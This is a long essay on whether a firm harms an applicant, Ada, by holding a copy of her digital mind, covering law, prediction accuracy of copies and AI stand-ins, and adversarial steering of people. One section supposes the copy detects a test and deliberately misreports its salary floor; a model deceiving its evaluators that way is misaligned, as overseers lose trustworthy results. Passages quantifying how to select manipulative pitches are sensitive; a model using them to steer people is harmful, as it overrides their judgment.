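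On Stefánsson's account, whether the stored copy put Ada at risk depends on facts such as whether the analysts had the password and whether the hiring manager had asked for a forecast. That seems sensible, but it makes the account awkward to use on Ada's behalf, because the more an ideal reasoner could foresee, the fewer pure risks there are. If the reasoner could foresee everything the firm would do, then a file that nobody ever ran was never a risk to her.

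The philosopher John Oberdiek gives a third argument, based on autonomy. If someone lays a trap on a path, walking there is no longer a safe option for you, even if you never go that way. Raz holds that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of acceptable options. Bowen replies that this cannot explain what is wrong with playing Russian roulette on a sleeping housemate, who is not choosing anything at the time, or on a baby, who has no autonomy to lose. Ada is awake and in the middle of a choice, so Oberdiek's argument fits her better than the housemate. But the option she cares about is an ordinary negotiation with this firm, and in the storage version she had one and got $100,000.

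Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, makes a narrower claim about people who deliberately put someone at risk because they want to hurt that person. She argues that treating the victim as a target sets back the victim's interest in dignity, whether or not the plan succeeds. In one of her examples, a daughter aims a gun at her mother from a distance and gives up only because a car blocks her view. Placani thinks the mother is worse off even though nothing physically touched her.

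In the storage version, this means the firm has made Ada a target if it is keeping the copy until the salary talks begin, but not if the copy arrived in a batch of leaked files that nobody at the firm has sorted. Placani adds that reckless or negligent people can also damage the dignity of those they endanger, but she does not try to work out which risks do this, so the unsorted copy might or might not damage Ada's. Rowe objects that the insult does not depend on any real danger. Someone who fires what she wrongly believes is a loaded gun at you has insulted you just as much, so the risk isn't what harms you. That seems right, and it limits how much Placani's argument can help Ada. A firm that plotted to underpay her with the help of a bribed friend would insult her in the same way.

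All these accounts have trouble adding harms together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the firm will run Ada's copy and cut her salary by $19,000, and a 25% chance that it will do the same to Ben, another applicant whose copy it has. If risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, Ada has already suffered the equivalent of a $9,500 loss, and Ben one of $4,750. If the firm then underpays both, Ada's total harm is $28,500 and Ben's is $23,750, though each lost the same amount of pay.

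Finkelstein and Placani answer that the eventual harm absorbs the harm of the risk, so Ada and Ben each end up $19,000 worse off. Bowen, whose example this adapts, replies that the underpayment would then make Ada only $9,500 worse off than she already was, and Ben $14,250, which is strange because the underpayment is the same. He also asks why the harm of the risk should last only if the risked harm never happens. Absorption is reasonable as a rule about payments, since if the firm had already paid Ada $9,500 for the risk, it would be fair to subtract that from what it owed her later. But the rule does not explain how a risk made her life worse to begin with.

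The objections are stronger than the defenses, and the storage version is probably a wrong without a harm so far as risk is concerned. But the skeptic's case doesn't depend on this. Ada risked low pay, manipulation and exposure. If being at risk of those things is a harm, the skeptic can add it to her list as a sixth familiar harm, since anyone whose house key a burglar has copied faces the same sort of risk.

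### Exposed data in court

Courts have faced a similar question about people whose personal data is in the wrong hands or the wrong file but has not yet had consequences for them. The leading American case is *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided five to four in 2021. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, put alerts in people's files if their names matched names on a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a vehicle after a credit check flagged him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action*. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people.

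TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Court held that these people had suffered a "concrete" harm and could sue for damages over the inaccurate files. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to anyone during the period in question, so the Court held that they could not sue for those damages. It compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Supreme Court Decision TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) explains that defamation requires publication, without which the person's reputation is not damaged.

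The stored copy of Ada looks a lot like the letter in the drawer, but the forecast case is less clear. The Court listed several intangible harms that can count as concrete, including the disclosure of private information and "intrusion upon seclusion", the legal name for prying into someone's private affairs. Someone who reads your diary without permission has pried even if they tell nobody, and the analysts who watch Ada's copy are doing the same thing. So an American court could plausibly let her sue over the forecast but not over the stored file. The removal test separates the two cases in the same way.

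The plaintiffs in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* argued that the risk of TransUnion sending the alerts was harm enough. According to the summary accompanying the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, they offered no evidence that the risk had come true or that exposure to it had independently harmed them. Distress might have been such evidence, but people cannot be distressed about an alert they have never heard of. Unfortunately for someone like Ada, by keeping the copy secret, the firm also prevents the anxiety that might have given her a claim.

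Solove and Citron (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, attack the decision for greatly weakening privacy statutes, which often rely on individuals to sue. They call the Court's idea of privacy harm "crabbed" and write that for most of American history a plaintiff needed to show only that someone had infringed her rights. Justice Clarence Thomas made a similar historical argument in his dissent. Neither argument shows that the 6,332 people were harmed. If a violated right is enough to bring a case, Ada can sue over the stored copy without naming any interest it set back, and the skeptic about distinct harms has no reason to object.

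Later rulings have been more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a woman sue after hackers stole her records from a former employer and posted them online. The court treated the danger of identity theft as imminent, and it relied on her distress and on the time and money she had spent protecting herself. In 2023 the European Union's highest court held, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that the fear of misuse can itself be damage that deserves compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, in a case about outsiders who had collected Facebook users' personal details in bulk. It held that even a brief loss of control over one's data is damage, whether or not misuse or fear follows, and suggested that about €100 might be suitable compensation.

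The German ruling comes closest of these to recognizing a harm in the storage version. It is weak evidence about what harm is, because the judges were interpreting a European regulation that provides for "non-material damage", just as the American judges were interpreting a constitutional limit on their own power. The low figure may also mean little for Ada, since the Facebook data was things like phone numbers and the firm has a copy of her whole mind.

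Ordinary negligence law is closer to the American result. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2023) challenges the rule that a person who has only been put at risk gets no compensation, while *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* (Scheuerman 2024) defends it. Scheuerman uses the example of buyers who sue over a defective product before the defect has had any effect, and argues that the risk alone has not set back any of their interests.

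### Profiles, mock juries and copies

People have long tried to predict what their opponents will do. Negotiators read an opponent's old contracts and ask around about her temper. Trial lawyers pay people who resemble the likely jurors to hear a short version of a case, then listen to them argue about it. Before President Jimmy Carter met Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt at Camp David in 1978, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave him psychological profiles of both men. Its analysts contrasted Sadat's taste for the big picture with Begin's attention to detail and exact wording. In January 2025, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built a chatbot that let analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers.

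Few people think that Carter harmed Begin by reading the profile. If anything, they would have thought less of him had he come unprepared. The skeptic asks how the firm's treatment of Ada is different. Like Carter, the firm wants to know how someone will respond to an offer, and it has found a more accurate way to learn. A series of cases could run from a rumor about Ada's temper, through a written profile and a chatbot trained on her emails, to an exact copy, with each step improving the forecast a little. If the rumor does her no distinct harm, the skeptic sees no step at which a distinct harm could begin.

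This kind of argument proves less than it seems to. A man who loses one hair at a time eventually goes bald, even though no single hair makes the difference. It matters more that two things besides the accuracy of the forecast change along the series.

One difference is where the information comes from. The profilers who studied Begin worked from his speeches, his history and the impressions of people who had met him, and he had some control over what he revealed. A copy of Ada's mind contains everything she has ever kept to herself. This is probably a difference in kind, and it explains why stealing a mind seems so much worse than studying a politician. But the skeptic already counts this difference as a worse invasion of Ada's privacy by the firm.

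The other change is that the holder can experiment. Carter could try an approach on Begin once, and Begin would remember it, whereas someone with a resettable copy can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. But this change comes before the last step of the series, since the CIA's analysts could presumably also restart their chatbot and ask it the same question in a hundred different ways. Their findings would be less useful than findings from a copy, because the chatbot may be a poor likeness, but they would be doing the same kind of thing. So if there is a difference in kind here, it is between files that a person can only read and stand-ins that she can experiment on, which include both the crude chatbot and the exact copy.

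A mock jury is a partial exception among the older methods, since lawyers can try different arguments on different groups. They learn how people of a certain sort respond, but because the real jurors are other people, they haven't searched for any individual juror's weaknesses.

### Being predictable and being free

Predictability alone doesn't seem to explain what is wrong with making an exact copy of Ada, because our friends predict us all the time without making us any less free. Ada's sister knows that Ada would turn down a job with an arms manufacturer at any salary. The refusal is still Ada's own, and her sister can be sure of it only because Ada has firm convictions. Most of us would not want to be much harder to predict than this. A person whose friends could never tell whether she would keep a promise would not be freer than Ada in any way worth having.

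A prediction also doesn't push anyone toward the predicted choice. Rowe points out that the predictor's knowledge has no effect on which ball comes up in his lottery machine. The firm's forecast likewise has no effect on Ada as long as the result is lost. She reaches the same answer, for the same reasons, as she would have without the forecast.

The natural reply is that friends do not search for the input that will produce the choice they want. Ada's sister tries to predict what Ada will do, while the firm in the steering version has already decided that Ada will sign and tries to work out what to send her so that she does.

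This difference matters because it reduces Ada's influence on the outcome. Suppose the firm tries three thousand messages on the copy and picks the one that hints at her month without power. If she had never lived through that month, the copy would have ignored the hint, and the firm would have kept trying until it found something else that worked, perhaps a remark about her sister. Ada would still have signed, despite having a different history and different fears. What a person is like normally affects what she decides, but here, within the limits of what any message can do, it affects only which message she gets.

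That is a real answer to the comparison with friends, and it explains why steering is so much worse than forecasting, but it probably doesn't add anything to the list of harms. Friends sometimes search too. A husband may wait for his wife's second glass of wine before he brings up the motorcycle, and if he does it to get around her judgment, he is manipulating her. If the firm instead finds a good reason for Ada to take the job, such as the free computing time, she still makes her own decision. So the search seems to harm her when it ends in manipulation, which is already on the skeptic's list. If the firm finds nothing, or never sends what it finds, Ada has lost only privacy.

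The bargaining version is the hardest case for the skeptic, because the firm searches for the lowest offer that Ada's copy will accept but manipulates no one. Ada then accepts that offer for good reasons. Even if the firm had settled her answer before she heard the question, as a defender of strategic independence can say, her answer still depends on what she is like. If the lowest wage she would accept had been higher, the firm would have had to offer more. She has lost any chance of doing much better than that minimum, and that chance was worth $19,000 a year to her. The skeptic seems to be right about this case, unless someone can say what else was valuable about that chance.

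### Deletion or compensation

The dispute matters most while the firm has the copy but has not yet acted on it. At that point, Ada might want the firm to delete it and to pay her for the time the firm kept it.

Both sides can support deleting the copy. People who think that Ada has lost her independence will want the firm to give up its power over her. The skeptic will want to prevent the bad bargain and the manipulation, which doesn't require showing that a harm has already occurred. American law is similar. Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* summarizes the TransUnion ruling as allowing a person who faces a risk of future harm to ask a court for an order preventing it if the risk is imminent and substantial enough, though the risk does not entitle her to damages for the past.

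Deleting the copy can be too little or too much. In the forecast version, some of the firm's analysts already know Ada's wage floor, so a court would also have to keep them away from the people who set her salary. If the firm has run the copy, the copy may by now be a person with its own memories and a wish to go on living. Ada has a strong claim that the firm should not have the copy, but it is much less clear that she can demand its death. Moving it out of the firm's reach might serve her just as well.

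The two sides disagree about compensation. Rowe points out that many people think a wronged person is owed compensation only if someone has also harmed her, so many more acts would call for payment if risks were harms. A skeptic who accepts that condition would award Ada nothing for the stored copy, something for lost privacy in the forecast version, and that plus the $19,000 a year in the bargaining version. A defender of distinct harm would compensate her in all four versions, and would then have to set an amount for lost independence without charging the firm twice for the same manipulation.

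A court could also make the firm pay Ada without deciding whether it harmed her. The philosopher David McCarthy has proposed that we hold people liable for imposing risks as such. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends this theory as a promising account of why careless people owe compensation. Courts have also sometimes made a trespasser pay a reasonable fee for using someone's land, even when the trespass did no damage. A court could similarly charge the firm what Ada would have asked for permission to keep a copy. But she might not have agreed at any price, and then the court would have no figure on which to base the fee.

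All of these remedies depend on Ada finding out about the copy. While the firm says nothing, she cannot ask for deletion or a fee, and by the time an offer of $81,000 makes her suspicious, the firm has already used the copy. A right to deletion would therefore do little for her unless the law also required whoever discovered the leak to tell her.

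## How accurately a copy predicts the original

In each version of Ada's story, the copy answers as she would. Both sides of the argument about distinct harm rely on this, because a copy that predicted Ada no better than her sister does would give the firm little new power over her. An exact copy starts out as accurate as any forecast could be, but nobody has been able to measure how quickly a copy of a digital mind loses that accuracy.

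### A month apart

The firm's copy of Ada is a month old. Since then, Ada has read things, argued with people and perhaps heard from another employer, while the copy has not changed. How much this matters depends on the decision. Ada would still turn down an arms manufacturer for the same reasons as a month ago, but the lowest salary she would accept changes more easily. If a rival has since offered her $83,000, she may well refuse the $81,000 that her copy accepts every time.

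The firm can correct for some of the drift by telling the copy the news before making the offer, but it can only pass on news it knows about. It can also leave a margin. If Ada's floor has moved by no more than $4,000, an offer of $85,000 is safe, and the firm still pays $15,000 less than it would have after ordinary haggling.

Pew Research Center had a similar problem with AI stand-ins for the members of its survey panel. According to *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), 37% of American adults approved of President Trump's performance in January 2026, and 34% did in April. Approval among the stand-ins was 46% both times, close to the 47% Pew had measured at the start of his term in early 2025. Out-of-date information probably explains only part of the error, since the stand-ins also missed some circumstances that arose before the model's knowledge cutoff.

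Even an up-to-date copy can mislead the firm if the copy and Ada receive the offer in different circumstances. The copy might consider the $81,000 offer alone in a simulated office, while Ada reads it with her sister on the phone telling her to hold out. The firm would have to simulate the sister as well to reproduce that conversation, and it has no copy of her.

### Long conversations

Small errors matter more when the firm wants to plan a whole conversation in advance. Suppose the copy's next reply matches Ada's 99% of the time, as long as the conversation has gone the same way so far. The copy would then have about a 60% chance of matching her throughout a 50-reply negotiation (0.99^50). At 95% accuracy, it would have about a 36% chance of matching her throughout a 20-reply conversation. After the first mismatch, the copy and Ada are having different conversations, and the rest of the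 forecast may be worthless.

These figures assume that errors are independent. If most errors come from one cause, such as a rival offer the copy has never heard of, they will cluster in the same conversations. In the extreme case, a copy that is 99% accurate per reply could be wrong throughout 1% of conversations and right throughout the rest, so the firm would predict 99% of conversations in full. The figures also depend on what counts as a match. The firm rarely cares about exact words, and "that's too low" and "I can't accept that" will usually lead to the same next move.

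A firm can keep errors from compounding by forecasting during the real conversation. After each of Ada's replies, it resets the copy, takes it through the conversation as it actually went, and asks only for the next reply. Every forecast then starts from what Ada really said, so at 99% accuracy the firm should expect about one mistake in a hundred replies.

Resynchronizing the copy with Ada is easy if it is a chatbot, because the firm can replace the copy's words in the transcript with hers. It is harder with a mind that remembers what it said. The firm can rerun such a copy until it gives the same reply as Ada, then continue from there. If the copy gives that reply in 30% of runs, this takes three or four tries on average. If the copy never gives it, the firm knows that its copy is out of date but not how to fix it. Resynchronizing also helps the firm predict only Ada's next reply, which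 is of limited use if it wanted to choose its opening offer based on how the talks would end.

### Choices that involve chance

Ada may not have a settled answer to every offer. Suppose that small random events in how she runs give her a 30% chance of accepting a particular one. The firm learns very little about that chance from a single run of the copy. After 1,000 runs, the share of acceptances will typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of 30% (one standard error, √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 0.0145).

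If a firm knows there is a 30% chance that Ada will accept its offer, its best guess is that she will refuse, and that guess will be wrong 30% of the time. The estimate is more useful for comparing offers, because the firm can see how much each extra thousand dollars raises that chance. Extra runs don't correct for how Ada has changed since the copy was made. A thousand runs of a month-old copy give a very precise estimate of how she would have answered a month ago.

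It can also be hard to tell which choices are random. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) point out in *Models that learn how humans learn* that the choices a model of a person fails to explain may be random, or the model may lack some mechanism that the person has. The holder of an exact copy can test for chance more directly, by running the copy repeatedly from the same saved state with the same input. If its answers differ, the variation must come from chance events in the software or the machine.

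### A copy that suspects a test

The copy may have reasons to doubt the offers in the firm's six-run search for Ada's wage floor. The date might be wrong, its messages to friends might go unanswered, or the firm might have made a "final" offer suspiciously early. If the clue is part of the setup, the copy will meet it again after every reset, so more runs won't average out the error.

Suppose the copy guesses that the firm is testing it and decides to refuse anything below $95,000, to make Ada look expensive. It refuses offers of $92,000 and $94,000 and accepts $95,000, $96,000, $100,000 and $108,000. Because these answers are consistent, the firm believes that Ada's floor is about $95,000. If it offers her $96,000, she gets $15,000 more than she would have if the copy had been honest. A frightened copy might instead accept a salary that Ada would refuse.

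The firm could look for signs of suspicion inside the running program if it understood the program well enough. Otherwise, like the company in Bradley and Saad's thought experiment about Emma, it would need to build a convincing world around the copy, which would take much more work than six short conversations.

### Stand-ins for real people

Researchers have built many surrogate models of people and compared the models' answers with the people's actual answers. A model can predict a population accurately but individuals poorly. For example, if 60% of applicants accept an offer, a model that predicts acceptance for a random 60% of them gets the total right, but on average only 52% of its predictions about individual applicants are correct.

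In *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022) used a network to predict players' moves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Given the first of nine moves, the network predicted the later ones well enough to match the group's overall rate of cooperation, but it still made errors about individual players.

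*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to simulate particular people. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and the researchers gave a language model each transcript and told it to imitate that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire, the simulations gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their earlier answers 81.25% of the time. For each person, the researchers divided the simulation's accuracy by the person's consistency, and they reported an average of 85%.

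Much of that accuracy came from what people share with others like them. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71% on the same measure. In economic games played for money, which are closer to Ada's situation, the interviews did not significantly reduce the size of the errors. In a revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the interview-based simulations scored 83%, and adding survey answers raised this only to 86%.

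In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia released Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions, which anyone can use to build "digital twins" of the respondents. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* that twins built this way were 72% accurate on questions the developers had held back, or 88% of the level that people reach when they answer the same questions twice. They then ran 19 new studies on people from the dataset and on their twins, covering 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a certain job.

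The study's accuracy score measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, relative to the range of possible answers, with 1 as a perfect score. The twins scored 0.748 and people scored 0.817 against their own earlier answers to other questions, but even random answers score 0.629. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) reports that in the published study, a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and one given no information about them scored 0.734. If the firm knows only that Ada's floor is between $60,000 and $124,000, a score of 0.748 means missing it by about $16,000 on average.

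The correlation across people, which measures how well the twins reflect differences between individuals, averaged about 0.2. Detailed personal data raised this figure, but it remained low. Peng and colleagues also tried building twins on Centaur, a version of the Llama language model trained on data from large numbers of people. They found its performance unsatisfactory, but note that the underlying model or how they formatted the questions may have been the cause.

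Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can score well while predicting little of what sets its person apart. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from the average. One person might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, and the firm wants to know this kind of deviation about Ada. In four public datasets, the language models' predictions accounted for 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations. Guessing the average answer for everyone gave a higher accuracy score than the language model in all four.

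Some of the deviation can't be predicted because people don't repeat it. Twin-2K-500 asked some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable over that time. Most of the stable part was specific to a person's view of one question, rather than a general habit such as giving high answers. The language model recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%. Richer profiles and other models also missed most of it, and the two models fine-tuned on people's answers did worse than the untuned versions.

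Newer tests measure how well models predict people in unfamiliar situations. HugAgent, a benchmark from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, tests how well models can use interviews with 54 people to predict their views on healthcare, surveillance and housing. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), the best model inferred people's current beliefs with 77.56% accuracy but predicted their answers in new scenarios with only 68.61%, compared with 85.66% for people's own consistency over two weeks. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49.36% of the time about whether someone would change their mind, which a negotiator needs to know when deciding whether to make a concession. When it predicted a change, it usually got the direction right.

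Models also seem to be worse at predicting the traits a manipulator would look for. CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ* (2026) describes a study of 645 people in which five models used interviews to predict 38 psychological measures. The models did relatively well on religiosity and extraversion, which come out in conversation, and worse on hidden anxiety and less obvious motives. They also tended to portray people as kinder and more honest than their own test answers suggested.

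Predicting populations is also difficult. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that stand-ins running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 missed the human results by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. The choice of model made a large difference. Pew's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country in January 2026, compared with 70% of the Claude stand-ins and 100% of stand-ins for the same people running on GPT-5.1.

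### Identical language models

Duplicates of a language model are the closest existing thing to exact copies of a mind. A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word) and then choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely word, so two copies given the same input should write the same text.

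Small differences in arithmetic can still make a copy's output differ from the original's. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Two machines, or one machine under different loads, may add the same numbers in a different order. If two candidate words are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then differ too.

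Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested what happens once identical models have different experiences. They made groups of eight clones of one model, Qwen3-122B-FP8, gave each clone a private briefing, and had some groups spend 30 rounds discussing how to divide a public budget. Before and after, each clone filled in a short personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. At temperature zero, the scores changed for clones that had talked, while clones that had talked to nobody got the same score both times, as expected of exact copies given identical input.

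The change was modest: in the main test, which allowed some randomness in the answers, clones that had talked shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those that had not, on a questionnaire with five-point answers. Other clones spent the 30 rounds reasoning alone. Their scores also shifted, and the difference between them and the clones that had talked was too small to be sure of. So an original might drift away from a frozen copy just by continuing to think, even if little happens to her.

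The clones' learned parameters never changed. Everything they had gone through was in the text and memory records they received as input, so an unused clone given the same records should answer like the experienced one, apart from chance. But if Ada learns by changing her own connections, as brains do, the firm can't update her copy by giving it a transcript.

### From stand-ins to an exact copy

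An exact copy might predict the original well even though some of the twins did poorly. At the moment of copying, it would have everything that was stable and particular about the person, most of which the language models behind the twins missed. The twins' better results aren't evidence that an exact copy would do well, since average answers account for so much of them.

The figures for people's own consistency are more useful, because they suggest how an old copy of a human mind might perform. If a two-week-old copy of one of Park's participants gave the answers the person gave two weeks ago, it would match the person's present answers about 81% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would get 20 answers in a row right less than 2% of the time, so assuming 99% accuracy per reply may be far too generous for a copy of that age. But people have little at stake in a survey and may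 tick a neighboring box without much thought. They are probably more consistent about the salary they would accept.

The copy-holder can also predict the original more accurately than someone who has only the person's old answers. The firm can run the copy many times and average out some of the randomness in the copy's replies. It can't average out the mood Ada was in when someone saved the backup, because every run starts in that mood. It would need backups from several days to do that.

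Researchers could measure how accurately a copy predicts the original by using a digital mind that agreed to the experiment. They would copy the mind, freeze the copy and let the original carry on. After an hour, a day, a week and a month, they would present new offers with real money at stake, once to the original and many times to the copy. Comparing runs from the same snapshot would show how often answers differ by chance, and any further disagreement with the original would come from drift, context or suspicion. The researchers could tell the copy the recent news in only some runs to see how much of the drift a holder can correct. They could also vary how well they disguised the test.

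Tests of a copy's accuracy would need to compare the copy with two simpler forecasts: the average answer of similar minds and the original's own latest answer to a similar question. Much of this is already possible with AI agents that keep long-term memories, though the results might not apply to minds that learn by changing their own connections. For Ada, the most relevant result would be how often she and her copy agree after a month on offers within a few thousand dollars of the lowest she would accept, because almost any method would predict that she would refuse $60,000 and accept $120,000.

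## Whether inputs found on a copy steer the original

To steer Ada, the firm has to find a message that works on the copy and hope it also works on her. Even a mediocre copy helps, because the firm can test many pitches on it and send her only the one that worked best.

### Choosing the best of a hundred

Suppose the firm writes 100 pitches for the $75,000 contract. The average pitch would get Ada to sign 30% of the time. The pitches' success rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 20% and 40%. A pitch chosen at random has a 30% chance of success. If the firm tests all 100 on a perfect copy and sends the best one, its chance rises to about 55%, because the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

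Now suppose the copy is imperfect, and the correlation between a pitch's success rates on the copy and on Ada is only 0.5. The winning pitch then keeps half its advantage when the firm sends it to Ada, and succeeds about 43% of the time. In general, the expected success rate is *m* + *r* × *z* × *s*, where *m* is the average success rate, *s* is the standard deviation, *r* is the correlation between copy and original, and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the best pitch in a batch typically beats the average.

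| Pitches tested | Success on Ada, perfect copy | Success on Ada, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 45% | 38% |
| 100 | 55% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 46% |

Improving the copy helps the firm more than writing more pitches. With a correlation of 0.5 between the copy and the original, it would have to test more than two million pitches to do as well as it would with 100 pitches and a perfect copy.

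These figures assume that success rates are normally distributed, which matters because the firm is interested only in the extremes. If half the pitches worked 20% of the time and the other half 40%, the mean and standard deviation would be the same as before, but the firm could never do better than 40%. The figures also assume that the correlation is as strong among the best pitches as among the rest. It might be weaker if the pitches that do best on the copy rely on a quirk that Ada has lost.

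Finally, the firm needs to run each pitch enough times to score it accurately. With only 20 runs per pitch, the random error in each score is about as large as the real differences between pitches. The winning pitch would then score around 65% on the copy but work on Ada only about 48% of the time, even if the copy were perfect, because its high score was partly luck.

The firm may not need a copy of Ada, because pitches that work on most minds will probably work on her too. It could test pitches on paid volunteers instead. If the correlation between Ada's responses and the average volunteer's were 0.8, the pitch that worked best on volunteers, out of 100, would succeed with Ada 50% of the time, and a perfect copy would add only 5 points. If the correlation were 0.2, the pitch chosen using volunteers would succeed 35% of the time, and the copy would add 20 points. So the copy gives the firm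 much more power over Ada only if what persuades her is largely peculiar to her.

### Steering people with a model of a population

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a neural network, which they call the learner model, to predict what people playing a simple game would do next. They then had a second program, the adversary, play against the learner model until it was good at getting the model to make the choices they wanted. Finally, they had the adversary play against people. The adversary needed far too many games to be trained on people directly, and a firm would want a copy of Ada for the same reason.

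In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to make players prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not make the target pay more often.

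The researchers trained the learner model on the choices of 484 people from an earlier experiment, then tested the adversary on 157 new people. The new players chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. Against the learner model, the adversary reached 76.4%, so about three-quarters of its influence over the model carried over to the new players. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that some of the shortfall may come from differences between the two groups of people.

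The adversary relied mainly on timing. It put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square and so would not see them. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get nothing, and go back to the target. The adversary waited until they had gone back, then put a reward on the square they had just left.

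This strategy depended on the kind of learner the adversary had trained against. The researchers trained another adversary on Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it steered the algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time. When they swapped the two adversaries in simulations, the one trained on human data got the algorithm to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on the algorithm got the model of human players to choose it 58.1% of the time. A method that exploits one kind of learner may therefore have little effect on another, even in a simple game.

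The second game tested self-control. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it had no information about how a particular player was doing. It put more of the rare symbols toward the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that players did not become alert to them. Even with so little control, an adversary trained on a model of 770 people had a small effect on 139 new players, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

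The third game is the most like a negotiation. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units of money and could give any amount to a trustee. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the trustee then chose how much to give back. One adversary, a computer program, played the trustee and tried to make as much money as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once the investor trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. It learned this strategy, which nobody had programmed, by playing against a model of 232 people. When it played against 209 human investors, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

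Dezfouli and colleagues designed another adversary to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible. In a test with 155 people, the gap between the investor's and trustee's earnings was smaller with this adversary than with random repayment or the profit-seeking adversary. The same kind of search can therefore be used for a fair purpose, although the investors had not agreed to it in either case.

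These results show that weaknesses found in a stand-in can be real weaknesses in people. What a copy of a particular person would add is still unknown, because the learner model described a population and no participant faced an adversary trained on a model of them alone. In the first and third games, the adversary did adjust to each player's choices during play, which may be most of what a skilled manipulator needs.

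The players also had only cents at stake, and the adversary controlled much of what they saw. Ada, by contrast, can read the contract, ask her sister and look at other jobs. The firm can choose its messages and offers, but it does not control whether anyone else rewards her for signing.

The experiments also point to a difference between a surrogate model and a copy. Searching for ways to exploit a model tends to push it into unusual situations that its training data may not cover. Its predictions there may be poor, so the search may exploit the model's mistakes rather than people's weaknesses. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem. A faithful emulation of Ada would have less of this problem because it would work through an unusual situation with the same machinery she uses.

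### Designing images for one brain

Neuroscientists have come closer to steering a particular individual, although they steer only single brain cells. They record how an animal's neurons respond to pictures, train a network to predict those responses, and use this "digital twin" to design new pictures, which they then show to the same animal.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, did this with mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They trained a digital twin of these neurons overnight. For each chosen neuron, they used the twin to find the image predicted to excite it most, along with 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but were each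 predicted to produce at least 85% of that peak response. On the second day, they showed these images to the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the 20 images produced 75% of the peak response on average.

The images mostly affected the neurons they were meant for. When Ding and colleagues ran more than 41 million pieces of natural photographs through the twin, only 0.006% produced a predicted response as strong as the designed images did, so someone using trial and error on a live animal would almost never find an input this effective.

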